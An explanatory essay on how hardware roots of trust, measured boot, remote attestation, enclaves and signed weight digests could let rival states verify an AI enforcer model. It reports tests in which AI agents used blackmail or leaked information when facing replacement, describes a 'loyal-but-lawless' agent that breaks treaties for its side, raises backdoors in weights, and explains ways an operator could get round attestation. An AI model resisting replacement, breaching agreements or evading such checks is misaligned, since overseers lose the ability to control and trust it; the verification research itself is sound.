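# What hardware roots of trust and remote attestation can establish about an AI system

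## Why is it circular to trust an AI enforcer, and which part could hardware check?

A hardware root of trust is a component inside a computer chip that holds a secret key and must be trusted for the rest of the machine's security to hold. As the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. It can later sign the record and send it to someone far away, who checks the signature and learns which software the machine started. Engineers call this procedure remote attestation and the signed record an attestation report.

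Cloud computing gave the idea much of its commercial importance. A cloud customer's program runs on someone else's machine, and the operator (whoever controls the machine and the building it is in) can ordinarily read or change anything on it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) explains that customers no longer have to take the operator's word, because the chip gives them information they can verify. TEEs are trusted execution environments, also called enclaves, which are regions of a machine that the hardware isolates from its operator.

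Some researchers on AI governance hope that rival states could use the same tools on each other's AI systems. A model's code and its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it responds. Attestation could in principle show which code and weights a distant machine is running. That would not establish that the model will behave as intended, least of all when it has power over the states checking it.

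### Two states and a model

Suppose two rivals, A and B, agree to cap the size of their AI training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. So A and B need verification, which Scher and Thiergart define in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules.

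States have verified each other's compliance without trust before. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how, for two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. The x-rays revealed little beyond whether a container held a banned missile. But the evidence on whether A has kept to a training cap is in its computer logs, which would also expose the designs of its models and perhaps the work of its military. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a tradeoff between security and transparency that has undercut past arms-control agreements.

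A and B therefore consider a go-between. They would place a model, E, in a data centre on A's soil, let it read A's logs there, and have it send B only a verdict on whether A has complied. If A has broken the cap, E could also act, say by shutting down the machines concerned. That makes E an AI enforcer: an AI system with authority to check compliance with an agreement and to act on what it finds. (A second copy on B's soil could check B. The difficulty there is the same with the letters exchanged, so one copy is enough to follow.)

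An article in Lawfare, a site on national-security law, explains why such an arrangement is attractive. With privacy-preserving computation, A can run agreed code on its private data, and B, who sees only the result, can be certain that the correct code ran on the correct data. But the article is about ordinary code, whose rules both sides can read line by line in advance, and nobody can simply look up a model's rules in its weights.

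A more ambitious reason to want an enforcer is to solve commitment problems, in which a bargain would suit both sides but neither can bind itself to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon listed these in 1995 among the reasons rational parties end up in conflict. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that AI could solve them. Parties with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it, including military capabilities if necessary.

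### The circularity problem

That proposal works only if the systems are aligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a system aligned with a goal if it is competent at achieving the goal and deviates only by accident, never through actions optimised to defy it. E's goal must be the one in the agreement, so obeying one government is not enough. A model that does exactly what A's government wants would be worthless to B. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a version of this, the "loyal-but-lawless" agent or henchman, which breaks a treaty whenever it judges that a breach would help its own side, with or without an order. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish an ordered breach from an unordered one, so they may assume the state ordered it. A state that intends to comply would then struggle to prove it.

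So E may well be fair, and A may sincerely believe it is, but B can still have no good reason to rely on it.

1. B can safely rely on E only if B has good grounds to believe that E is aligned with the agreement.
2. Nobody has a method that establishes alignment from the weights alone, so B's grounds must come from elsewhere.
3. The available sources are the word of E's makers, the judgement of other AI systems that examine E, and E's own answers and conduct.
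4. Each source gives B grounds only if B already trusts it.
5. B does not. If it trusted makers under A's influence it would hardly need an enforcer, and the examining systems raise the same doubt as E.
6. Therefore B cannot come to rely on E without trust that it does not have.

This is the circularity problem, though strictly only relying on E's own answers is circular. Relying on other AI systems creates a regress, and relying on the makers brings back the rivalry that the enforcer was meant to get around.

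The first premise appears in the work of Finnveden and his co-authors and in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research questions about governance under very fast technological growth. *Project Ideas* says that if someone had solved the alignment problem, they could build an AI system that keeps a given promise and then put it in charge. The commitment device therefore depends on alignment and does not help achieve it. The same regress appears in *AGI and Lock-in*, which recommends that reliable systems supervise and test newer or more experienced ones to keep an AI-run institution true to its goals over long periods. An institution can do this if it starts with one system it knows to be safe, but B has no such system.

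*Treaty-Following AI* gives some evidence that B's doubt is reasonable. In tests, leading AI agents used blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or when the company's direction shifted away from their assigned goal, often against direct commands. Test scenarios are weak evidence of how often an enforcer would misbehave in service, but these results are enough to rule out assuming good behaviour by default.

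The argument has weak points. Premise 1 sounds as if B needed certainty, and it doesn't. Let *G* be what B gains from an agreement with a fair enforcer, *L* what it loses if E quietly covers for A, and *p* the probability that E is fair. Relying on E beats having no agreement when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, B needs *p* above 90%. That is a high bar, but it is one that evidence can reach by degrees. B may also need less than full alignment. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction need not settle every edge case as its creators would, as long as it stops all egregious uses and rarely interferes with normal activity. Nor, in their scenario, does it need to be superhuman, or to compete with less careful systems, which leaves room for slow and expensive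 methods of checking it. (Their scenario assumes an institution strong enough to keep unaligned competitors out of use, and A and B have no such thing.)

Premise 3 also leaves out an option. A could give B a copy of the weights, and B's engineers could test it on B's own machines, where A has no influence. The drawback for A is that B could use the copy to search for inputs that make E give wrong verdicts. The model could also still contain a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only on a secret trigger, which B's tests may never hit. *Project Ideas* raises this risk, along with data poisoning, for any joint AI project between competitors who distrust each other. Still, B would have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone else's word, provided that the E in A's data centre is the E that B tested. Hardware could help check that condition, because it concerns only files and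 machines.

### Digests, signatures and chains of certificates

B can compare two copies of a model without having them side by side, by comparing their digests. A hash function *H* takes a file of any length and returns its digest, a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, but its digest fits on one line. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same digest, and if a single bit of the file changes, the digest in practice changes completely.

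There are more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. Security depends on such pairs being hard to find. An attacker with no better method than guessing needs around 2^256 attempts to find a second file that matches a given digest, but only around 2^128 to find any two files that match each other. The smaller number applies if A builds E, because A could then try to prepare an honest model and a rigged one with the same digest before B sees either. Both numbers are far beyond any computer. However, a digest doesn't measure similarity, so a harmless rounding of the weights and a malicious edit both produce a new digest, and the new digest doesn't show which change was made.

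Suppose B computes *d* = *H*(*W*) for the weights *W* that it tested. If A's data centre sends back *d*, B has learned nothing, since A's technicians know the right answer and could type it in. B needs evidence that the number came from the chip, which a public-key signature can provide. The chip holds a secret key *sk*, and the matching public key *pk* is available to everyone. The chip computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly *m*. B first sends a fresh random number *n*, and the chip signs *d* and *n* together so that A can't replay an old report.

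B must also know that *pk* belongs to a genuine chip and not to a laptop in A's intelligence service. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The vendor, the company that makes the chip, signs a certificate for an intermediate key, that key signs one for the chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. B checks each signature in turn and needs only the vendor's root public key in advance. Without this certificate chain, as Gloria Z puts it, "all we know is that some key signed the hash." Even with the chain, B has to trust the vendor, because no higher authority certifies the root key.

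The mathematics covers the signatures and the digests. Whether a signed digest is true also depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the claim would break if they failed, whether or not they deserve trust. For E, the base would include the processor and its firmware, the software that starts the machine, the core of the operating system, the driver for the graphics chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, and the program that feeds inputs to the weights. Engineers try to keep the base small because each part could contain a bug or a deliberate flaw.

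### Five claims inside "B can trust E"

In commercial use, the adversary is typically a cloud operator or service provider that might cut corners. Gloria Z contrasts this with a treaty, where the adversary is a nation-state that wants to train models covertly, may have had physical access to the data centre in advance, and has leverage over chip vendors. Against this adversary, "B can trust E" splits into five claims, and hardware bears on each differently.

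The first is identity, meaning that the machine is running these weights and this code. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the identity of a model, which a hash of its weights can identify, from that of an agent, which also depends on its standing instructions and tools. E has the same weights whether it is told to report every breach or to overlook small ones, so B also needs digests of the instructions and settings. Hardware addresses identity directly through measured boot, in which each stage of start-up records a digest of the next before handing over control.

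The next claim, environment, is that nobody can alter E or read its memory while it runs. Reading matters because technicians who could watch E at work might learn exactly what it overlooks. Enclaves are designed to prevent both, but they support the claim only as far as their isolation holds against an operator with physical access to the hardware.

E's history covers how it was made, what data it was trained on and which tests it passed. A digest identifies the finished weights but contains no information about their history. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's training and evaluation, gives no cryptographic guarantee about the model in use. Hardware can provide evidence of this history only if the training and tests ran on machines that produced signed records at the time.

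For exclusivity, B must believe that nothing else is running and that nobody else is giving orders. Weights are easy to copy, and Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model or no monitoring, and neither machine could detect the other. The arrangement would also fail if someone in A's government could overrule E's verdicts. Hardware can establish exclusivity only in part, because a report covers the deployment that produced it but not whatever else is running in the building or the chain of command.

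The last claim is that E is aligned, meaning that it will do what the agreement intends, even in cases its drafters never foresaw. Hardware does not check this claim directly, because it measures files and settings. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The other four claims still matter to alignment, because whatever B learns about it, from its own tests or otherwise, concerns a particular set of weights under particular conditions. Those findings apply to the machine on A's soil only if the same weights are running there unaltered and nobody can overrule them.

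## How does a machine measure its own software and prove the result to a stranger?

B can't rely on a program on A's machine to report what the machine is running, because anyone who changed the software could also have changed that program. Antivirus makers met the same problem in the late 1990s. Malicious code with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable it, and attackers had begun to target the firmware and the bootloader, which antivirus programs rarely examine. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes how an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, responded by putting the record of a machine's software in a separate chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Programs on the main processor can add to this record but cannot rewrite it.

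The consortium wanted the chip in as many computers as possible, so it could add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, which limited what the chip could do. A TPM can hash, encrypt and sign, and it holds secret keys and a small set of registers, which are memory slots of fixed size. It only responds to commands and never inspects the computer's memory, so the measurements have to come from the same software that A might have replaced. The design still works because of the order of events at start-up.

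### Measured boot

When the power comes on, the processor always starts by running code that the manufacturer has stored where nobody should be able to overwrite it. This code hashes the firmware (the software that prepares the memory and other hardware), sends the digest to the TPM, and only then lets the firmware run. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, a small program that finds the operating system on the disk. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can then measure the application. For E, the application is the program that loads the weights and feeds them inputs.

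Nothing measures the start-up code, since nothing runs before it. If A could replace it, A could install a version that sends the TPM all the expected digests and then starts any software A chooses, and no later check would detect this. Osborn and Challener therefore want the start-up code completely write-protected. B has to trust this code as well as the signing chip, although people often use "root of trust" for the chip alone.

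A stage cannot write a digest straight into a TPM register. It can only request an operation called extend:

register_new = SHA-256(register_old || digest of the next stage)

The two bars mean that the chip joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. The register starts at a fixed value, normally all zeros, and the registers that record start-up return to that value only when the machine restarts. Each extend turns 64 bytes back into 32, so one register can absorb any number of measurements. If the firmware, bootloader and kernel have digests *d1*, *d2* and *d3*, the register ends up holding

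SHA-256(SHA-256(SHA-256(0 || *d1*) || *d2*) || *d3*).

Real digests are too long to follow by eye, so this toy example uses numbers below 100. The rule is new = 3 × old + digest, keeping only the last two digits. The approved firmware has digest 12, the bootloader 45 and the kernel 7.

| What the machine starts | Digests, in order | Register after each extend | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved stages | 12, 45, 7 | 12, 81, 50 | 50 |
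| An altered bootloader | 12, 46, 7 | 12, 82, 53 | 53 |
| No bootloader | 12, 7 | 12, 43 | 43 |
| The first two stages swapped | 45, 12, 7 | 45, 47, 48 | 48 |

A changed, missing or reordered stage gives a different final value each time. The toy rule is easy to cheat, though. With the altered bootloader the register stands at 53, and A's software could then extend an invented digest, 91. Three times 53 plus 91 is 250, so the register returns to 50, the approved value. The same trick against SHA-256 would require finding a digest that, joined to the current register, hashes to the approved value, which is about as hard as finding a second file to match a given digest.

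This is why B can rely on measurements that come from A's own machine. If A has replaced any stages, the approved code before the first replacement measures it correctly, so its true digest is in the register before it runs. The replacement can then send false digests for every later stage, but it can't remove its own. This argument assumes that the approved stages have no exploitable flaws. If A can take over the approved bootloader by giving it a malformed file, the bootloader's digest will still match the approved one even though it no longer behaves as intended.

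B also learns very little from a final value that doesn't match. The machine therefore keeps a log of the individual measurements in ordinary memory. B can run the log through the extend rule and check whether the result matches the register. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false one won't reproduce the register's value.

Osborn and Challener write that a register represents a unique sequence of measurements, assuming that the hash function is one-to-one. No hash function is one-to-one, but the assumption is a workable approximation until people can find two files with the same digest. Version 1.2 of the TPM specification allowed only SHA-1, an older hash function designed to withstand about 2^80 attempts at finding such a pair. An attack in 2005 cut that to 2^69, and by 2013 estimates stood at around 2^61.5. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced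 an actual pair. A could therefore prepare an honest and a rigged bootloader with the same SHA-1 digest.

A TPM 2.0 chip can keep a separate bank of registers for each hash function it supports, and the options include SHA-256 and SM3, a Chinese national standard. Each boot stage could send the chip both a SHA-256 and an SM3 digest, and rival governments could each check the one whose design they trust, or both.

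### Secure boot does a different job

Measured boot lets any software run. A machine with a tampered kernel starts normally, but its register holds a different value. Secure boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, has the firmware check the bootloader's signature and refuse to run the bootloader if the signature is missing or wrong.

Secure boot protects a computer's owner against malware. It does little for B, because the check happens inside A's building and leaves nothing B can verify. The owner of an ordinary PC can also turn secure boot off or add their own signing key. Even with the right keys in place, the check accepts any version the signer ever signed, including old ones with known flaws, until somebody revokes them.

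Osborn and Challener call measured boot a much more comprehensive security measure than secure boot, but the two are complementary and a machine can run both. PCs with a TPM generally record whether secure boot is on and which keys it accepts, so a remote party can learn this from the measurements.

### Remote attestation

So far the record is in a chip on A's soil. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for getting such a record to someone else. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It divides the work into roles. The attester, here A's machine, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to accept E's verdicts. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the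 chip, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect.

With a TPM, the exchange runs as follows.

1. B's verifier generates a random number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to A's machine.
2. Software on the machine passes *n* to the TPM and requests a quote, which is the TPM's form of attestation report, for a chosen set of registers.
3. The TPM hashes the register values and signs the result together with *n*, using a key that never leaves the chip unencrypted.
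4. The machine sends back the signed quote, the log and the certificates.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the vendor's root key and checks that nobody has revoked them. Then it checks the signature and confirms that *n* is the number it sent.
6. The verifier replays the log, confirms that the outcome matches the signed registers, and compares the entries with its reference values.

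A's software carries the messages in both directions but gains little from this. It can't alter a quote without invalidating the signature, and if it withholds the quote, B has no evidence. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party assume by default that the attester is not compliant, so a missing quote counts as a failure.

Besides quotes, a TPM will sign ordinary data on request, so A might write a fake quote and ask the chip to sign it. TPM 2.0 prevents this by starting every genuine quote with a fixed marker. An attestation key, the kind that signs quotes, will not sign outside data that begins with the same marker.

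B also has to link the signing key to the TPM's vendor. The vendor certifies a permanent key in each TPM, but if a PC used that key for every signature, anyone who received the signatures could track its owner. TPMs therefore sign quotes with separate attestation keys. To link the two keys, a certificate authority encrypts a secret to the permanent key so that the chip will release it only if it also holds the attestation key. If the right secret comes back, the authority certifies the attestation key. B can act as the authority itself to avoid trusting another party. B also needs a certificate from the computer's manufacturer that ties the TPM to that particular machine, because a genuine TPM wired to a different computer would sign whatever measurements that computer sent.

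B would be wise to act as its own verifier as well, which the RFC permits. Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements with an outside verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier for appraisal. Both suit a bank or hospital that lacks the expertise to interpret raw measurements. But B would have to trust the outside verifier as much as the chip, and rival states might struggle to find one that both sides accept.

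Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Attestation gives B evidence only about the aspects of trustworthiness that somebody thought to measure, and B still has to decide whether to trust the system.

Attestation can also control access to data. One use that Birkholz and colleagues list is for a manufacturer to withhold a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, until a device passes attestation. A TPM can do this locally through sealing, which encrypts data so that the TPM will decrypt it only when its registers hold particular values. Microsoft's BitLocker uses sealing to keep a disk locked if malware has changed the bootloader. B could similarly withhold a key that E needs for its work. Altered software would then leave A without a working enforcer, whereas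 a failed check alone would not stop the enforcer from working.

### What the nonce proves about time

Suppose A's machine started on 1 March and B sends its nonce on 1 June. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report on or after 1 June, because nobody could have known *n* before then. It doesn't show when the measurements were made, and in this case they are three months old. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have produced the values in a report long before signing them, and give values from start-up as one example.

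B can narrow the gap by requesting quotes often. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of the chip's resets, so if quotes in April, May and June all show the same count, A did not reboot into different software between the first and the last. But frequent quotes will not reveal a change in memory that nothing measures. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence, and that a verifier can only decide how much delay it will accept.

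### Where reference values come from

How much B learns from a match with a reference value depends on what B knows about the software behind that value. If A supplies both a program and its digest, a match shows only that the machine is running the file that A supplied. B would like to read the program before relying on a match. People can read source code, but the digest covers the binary that the machine runs, which a program called a compiler produces from the source.

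B could compile the source itself and hash the result, but its digest will ordinarily differ from A's even when everybody is honest. Compilers and packaging tools often insert the build time or folder name, and they may process files in whatever order the disk returns them. B therefore can't tell whether a mismatch comes from these differences or from a backdoor.

A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The developers fix the versions of all the tools, replace timestamps with a constant and sort the files, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets the same binary, bit for bit. B can then read the source, compile it on its own computers, hash the output and compare that digest with the one in A's report. If they match, B knows which source code the measured binary came from without trusting A or whoever publishes the reference values. A can do the same, so neither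 state has to rely on the other for a reference digest.

The compiler is a weak point. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a rigged compiler can insert a backdoor into programs whose source code is clean, and can pass this behaviour on to new versions of itself. If A and B both use that compiler, their binaries will match and both will contain the backdoor. B's best defence is to check the compiler against one from an unrelated source, which is laborious but possible.

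Reading the source is laborious too. The full Linux kernel runs to roughly 40 million lines, of which a machine with a single purpose needs only a fraction. It is in both states' interest to leave out every driver and feature that E can do without, as that makes the code they have to read shorter. (A reproducible build covers the program around E but not its weights.)

If A's technicians install a security fix, the digest changes and B's verifier rejects the machine, just as it would after sabotage. The two states would have to agree on each new version, rebuild it, add the new reference value and remove the old one. If they leave the old value on the list, A can go back to the flawed version and still pass. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept a set or range of values, which suits version numbers and makes routine updates easier, but each extra value is another state of the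 machine that B has agreed to accept in advance.

Companies and agencies that use attestation have to do the same work on a larger scale, and the standards for it are still in progress. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, a 2026 draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise complex evidence. It leaves that work to verifiers, who need trusted endorsements and reference values as well as fresh evidence.

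### Enclaves

Measured boot with a TPM has two drawbacks for B. The trusted computing base includes all the software that starts the machine, including the maker's firmware. Measurement also provides no protection afterwards, so A's technicians might still read or change E's memory while it runs, through a hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) or with a probe on the memory chips.

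Some processors partly address the first drawback because they can begin a fresh chain of measurement without a reboot. The processor measures a chosen piece of code and records the result in special registers that ordinary software can't reset. This removes much of the start-up software from the chain. Enclaves also start from a smaller piece of software, and they add protection while it runs.

An enclave relies on access control and memory encryption. On each attempt to read or write memory, the processor checks who owns that part of it and blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor, which could read everything on a normal machine. The processor also encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor, so someone who removes the chips or taps the wiring gets only scrambled bytes.

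Encrypting an enclave's memory doesn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting it with garbage, restoring an older encrypted copy or swapping two pages. Early versions of AMD's technology had this weakness. The SNP version added a table that the processor uses to track each page's owner and block the host's writes. Someone with physical access to the memory wiring can bypass these checks by restoring an old copy there. The first generation of Intel's SGX guarded against this with a tree of digests over the protected memory, but later server versions dropped the tree to support far larger enclaves.

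Four commercial systems show how much the details vary.

| System | What it isolates | What it measures | What enforces the isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | The enclave's initial contents and layout, plus the key of the developer who signed it | The processor |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial memory, plus four registers that software inside can extend | The processor and an Intel software module |
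| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Initial memory and processor state | The processor and a small security processor on the same chip |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's own | The enclave image, with separate values for its kernel and application, plus details of the parent machine | Amazon's hypervisor, on Amazon's hardware |

SGX (Software Guard Extensions) has the smallest trusted computing base. The host's operating system loads the enclave page by page, and the processor adds each page's position, permissions and contents to a running hash. If the operating system loads the wrong pages, the final digest will not match the expected value. To use SGX, developers have to split their programs or package them with a substitute for the operating system. Early SGX processors set aside only about 128 megabytes of memory for enclaves, which is far too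 little for a large model.

TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) create confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that each contain a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. Existing software runs in them almost unchanged, so they suit something like E better. The trusted computing base is also larger, because the enclave's security now depends on the guest's kernel being free of flaws.

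In many set-ups, a confidential virtual machine's launch digest covers only its firmware, because the kernel and application load from disk later. A verifier who checks only that digest can't tell which kernel or application is running. Measured boot has to continue inside the virtual machine, with each stage extending a register as it would on a physical computer. TDX has four registers for this purpose. SEV-SNP has no equivalent in hardware, so builders either put the kernel's digest into the firmware image, where the launch measurement covers it, or run a software TPM inside the protected machine.

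Writers disagree about whether Nitro Enclaves count as hardware enclaves like the other three. Amazon's documentation describes them as hardened virtual machines with no permanent storage, no interactive login and no network beyond a local channel to the parent machine. It attributes their isolation to the Nitro hypervisor, which also separates customers' virtual machines from one another. TDX and SEV-SNP treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker, whereas Nitro relies on it for protection, although it runs on hardware that Amazon designed for the purpose.

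A Nitro enclave therefore protects a customer's program from the customer's own administrators. Protection from Amazon depends on Amazon itself, which states that its staff cannot log in to these machines. Nitro doesn't meet the strict definition, a region that hardware isolates from the machine's operator, because Amazon is the operator. Nitro may be adequate for a hospital, but if A and B used it, one company would run the data centre, provide the isolation and certify the report.

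All four systems let the enclave include data of its choice in the signed report. B may check a report only once a week, but it receives verdicts all the time and needs to know that each one came from the machine it checked. The program around E can therefore generate a signing key inside the enclave and put the digest of the public half in the report. After that, any verdict that verifies under the key came from software holding the secret half, and if the program never reveals that half, the software is the enclave. To confirm that it doesn't, B should find the code that handles the key when it reads the source.

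### What a valid report establishes

If the report passes every check, B has a signed statement, made after B sent its random number, that approved software was loaded at launch on a genuine chip, though each part of that statement is narrower than it sounds.

"Approved" means that the measurements match values on B's list. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and the verifier's policy defines what counts as good. If B approved a program with a bug, a match confirms that the program is the buggy one B approved.

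A "genuine chip" is one whose key the vendor has certified. The attestation report doesn't show where the chip is or whether anyone has opened the case, and someone who has extracted the key can use it to sign any report from any location.

The words "at launch" are the most likely to mislead, because the software can change afterward. Suppose the approved operating system allows remote login, as many do. An hour after start-up, A's technician logs in, stops the program that runs E and starts a different one. If nothing measures the new program, the next report will contain the same measurements as the last, with a valid signature and a fresh nonce. The chip has worked correctly throughout, and B's mistake was to approve software that allowed this.

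Measured software can extend the guarantee past launch by checking data before using it. For example, an operating system keeps reading files from disk long after it starts. Its builders can divide the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hash each block, pack the digests into new blocks of 128, and hash those in turn until one digest remains. A four-gigabyte disk has about a million blocks and needs three layers of digests. The builders put the last digest in the kernel's settings, which the boot process measures. Whenever the kernel reads a block, it checks the block against the digests above it, using at most four hashes, and refuses the data if any of them disagrees. A single measurement at launch therefore covers every later read from the disk.

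To protect E's memory, B should also accept only a build with no remote login, no way to load new kernel code, and no other channel through which A could change E's instructions after start-up. But E must read A's logs to do its job, and A controls what those logs contain. A could use a log file to exploit a bug in the program reading it and take control of the enclave without changing any measured byte.

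## Can a report show which weights produced an answer?

B wants to know whether a particular verdict came from the weights it tested. The launch measurement alone cannot show this, because a confidential virtual machine normally reads its model from disk after it has started, when the hardware has finished measuring. If A's technicians swap in a disk that holds another model, the measurement stays the same and B's checks still pass.

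Some designs deliberately leave the weights out of the report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for running models on somebody else's machines, puts a generic loader in the enclave. The loader contains nothing specific to any one model, so it can serve many models and may rarely need updating. That saves a cloud company work, but a valid report identifies only the loader.

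### Measuring the check

The solution is to measure both the code that will check the weights and the digest it will check them against. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from enclaves, does this with the kind of digest tree that protects an operating system's disk. Linux has this feature built in, and Android phones have used it on their system software since 2013.

1. Tinfoil, or anyone else, downloads a fixed version of the model, compares the files with the publisher's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. A program builds the tree over the image and outputs its root, which is 32 bytes long.
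2. The root goes into the kernel's command line, the start-up settings that the launch measurement covers.
3. The kernel then checks every read of the weights against the root, as it does for the system disk.

B still receives an ordinary launch report, but it now shows that the machine started with this root and a kernel that enforces it, so B can work out which weights the disk could deliver. B also has to read the source code to confirm that the serving program loads weights only from that disk, and not from the network or anywhere else.

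The kernel has to check every read from the disk. Many developers sign their model files and verify the signature once, after the download. Tinfoil rejected this approach because a hostile hypervisor could change the disk after the verification.

Tinfoil's customers can confirm that a proprietary model has the same root each time, even if they never see the weights. B has a copy of E, so it can also build the disk image on its own machines and compute the root itself, provided both states pack the files in exactly the same way.

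### Hashing a terabyte

SHA-256 processes a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores don't speed it up. At an assumed rate of one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes.

With a tree, the cores can share the work, because they can hash the 4,096-byte blocks separately. With 128 digests to a block, as before, the tree for a one-terabyte model has these layers.

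| Layer | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 244,140,625 |
| First layer of digests | 1,907,349 |
| Second layer | 14,902 |
| Third layer | 117 |
| Fourth layer | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the root. The four layers of digests add 7.9 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the model's size, the same overhead that Tinfoil measured. Sixty-four cores would hash the total of 1,008 gigabytes in about 16 seconds if the disks could deliver 64 gigabytes per second. Few machines have disks that fast, so in practice disk speed limits how fast the hashing runs.

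Tinfoil measured slower times. Packing and hashing a 554-gigabyte model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but this is done only once per model. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks than without, but a server typically does this only once each time it starts.

### From the weights to one verdict

The root limits what the machine can load, and B wants to tie it to a particular answer. The program around E can do this with the signing key that its attestation report vouches for, by signing a record for every verdict:

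record = root || *H*(settings) || *H*(*r* || prompt) || *H*(answer) || *i*

The root identifies the weights. The settings include E's standing instructions. B sees only the prompt's digest because the prompt contains A's logs. The program adds a random number *r* because B could otherwise guess likely logs and hash each guess until one matched. The last item, *i*, goes up by one with each verdict, so B will notice if A withholds an unwelcome one.

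The prompt's digest also commits A to what E read. If a dispute arises later, A can give an inspector the logs and *r* to check against the record. This check doesn't show whether the logs were complete.

The hardware does not check the model's arithmetic, so the link between the weights and the answer depends on the program. If a bug made the program return a stored answer from an earlier case, the record would still carry the right root and a valid signature. B can rule this out only by reading the code, which should be short enough to read.

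Certificates that bind an answer to its input, weights and enclave are not yet a commercial product. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) estimates that they need roughly five to ten years of further research. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, which lets the provider's own servers recognise the text when a customer sends it back, but outsiders can't use those signatures to verify which weights were running.

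A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically, without relying on the chip, that particular weights turned a hidden prompt into a given answer. B could check it without trusting the hardware vendor. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude, and Ansari finds demonstrations only for small models. These limits rule it out for a chatbot, but E might have only one case a week. If a verdict normally takes a minute, it would take 17 hours at a slowdown of 1,000, which would be soon enough for E, but almost two years at a slowdown of a million.

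### The graphics chips

The confidential virtual machine covers the processor and its memory, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Much of the technology is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on an H100 by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

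The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. NVIDIA's driver inside that machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. Neither can read the other's protected memory, so the sender encrypts the data and places it in ordinary memory that both can reach, and the receiver decrypts it. The encryption uses counters so that the receiver rejects replayed messages.

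A firewall on the GPU also restricts the host's access. Gu and colleagues read every address in the chip's 16-megabyte control region with confidential computing mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what they are for. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of their control messages but leave most of the metadata exposed, so someone who controls the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

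Accounts differ on whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that it is. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be unencrypted there for the GPU to use them, and that the firewall protects them. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package, because these are difficult and would probably destroy the chip. A government that owns the building could still attempt them if it were willing to lose a few chips.

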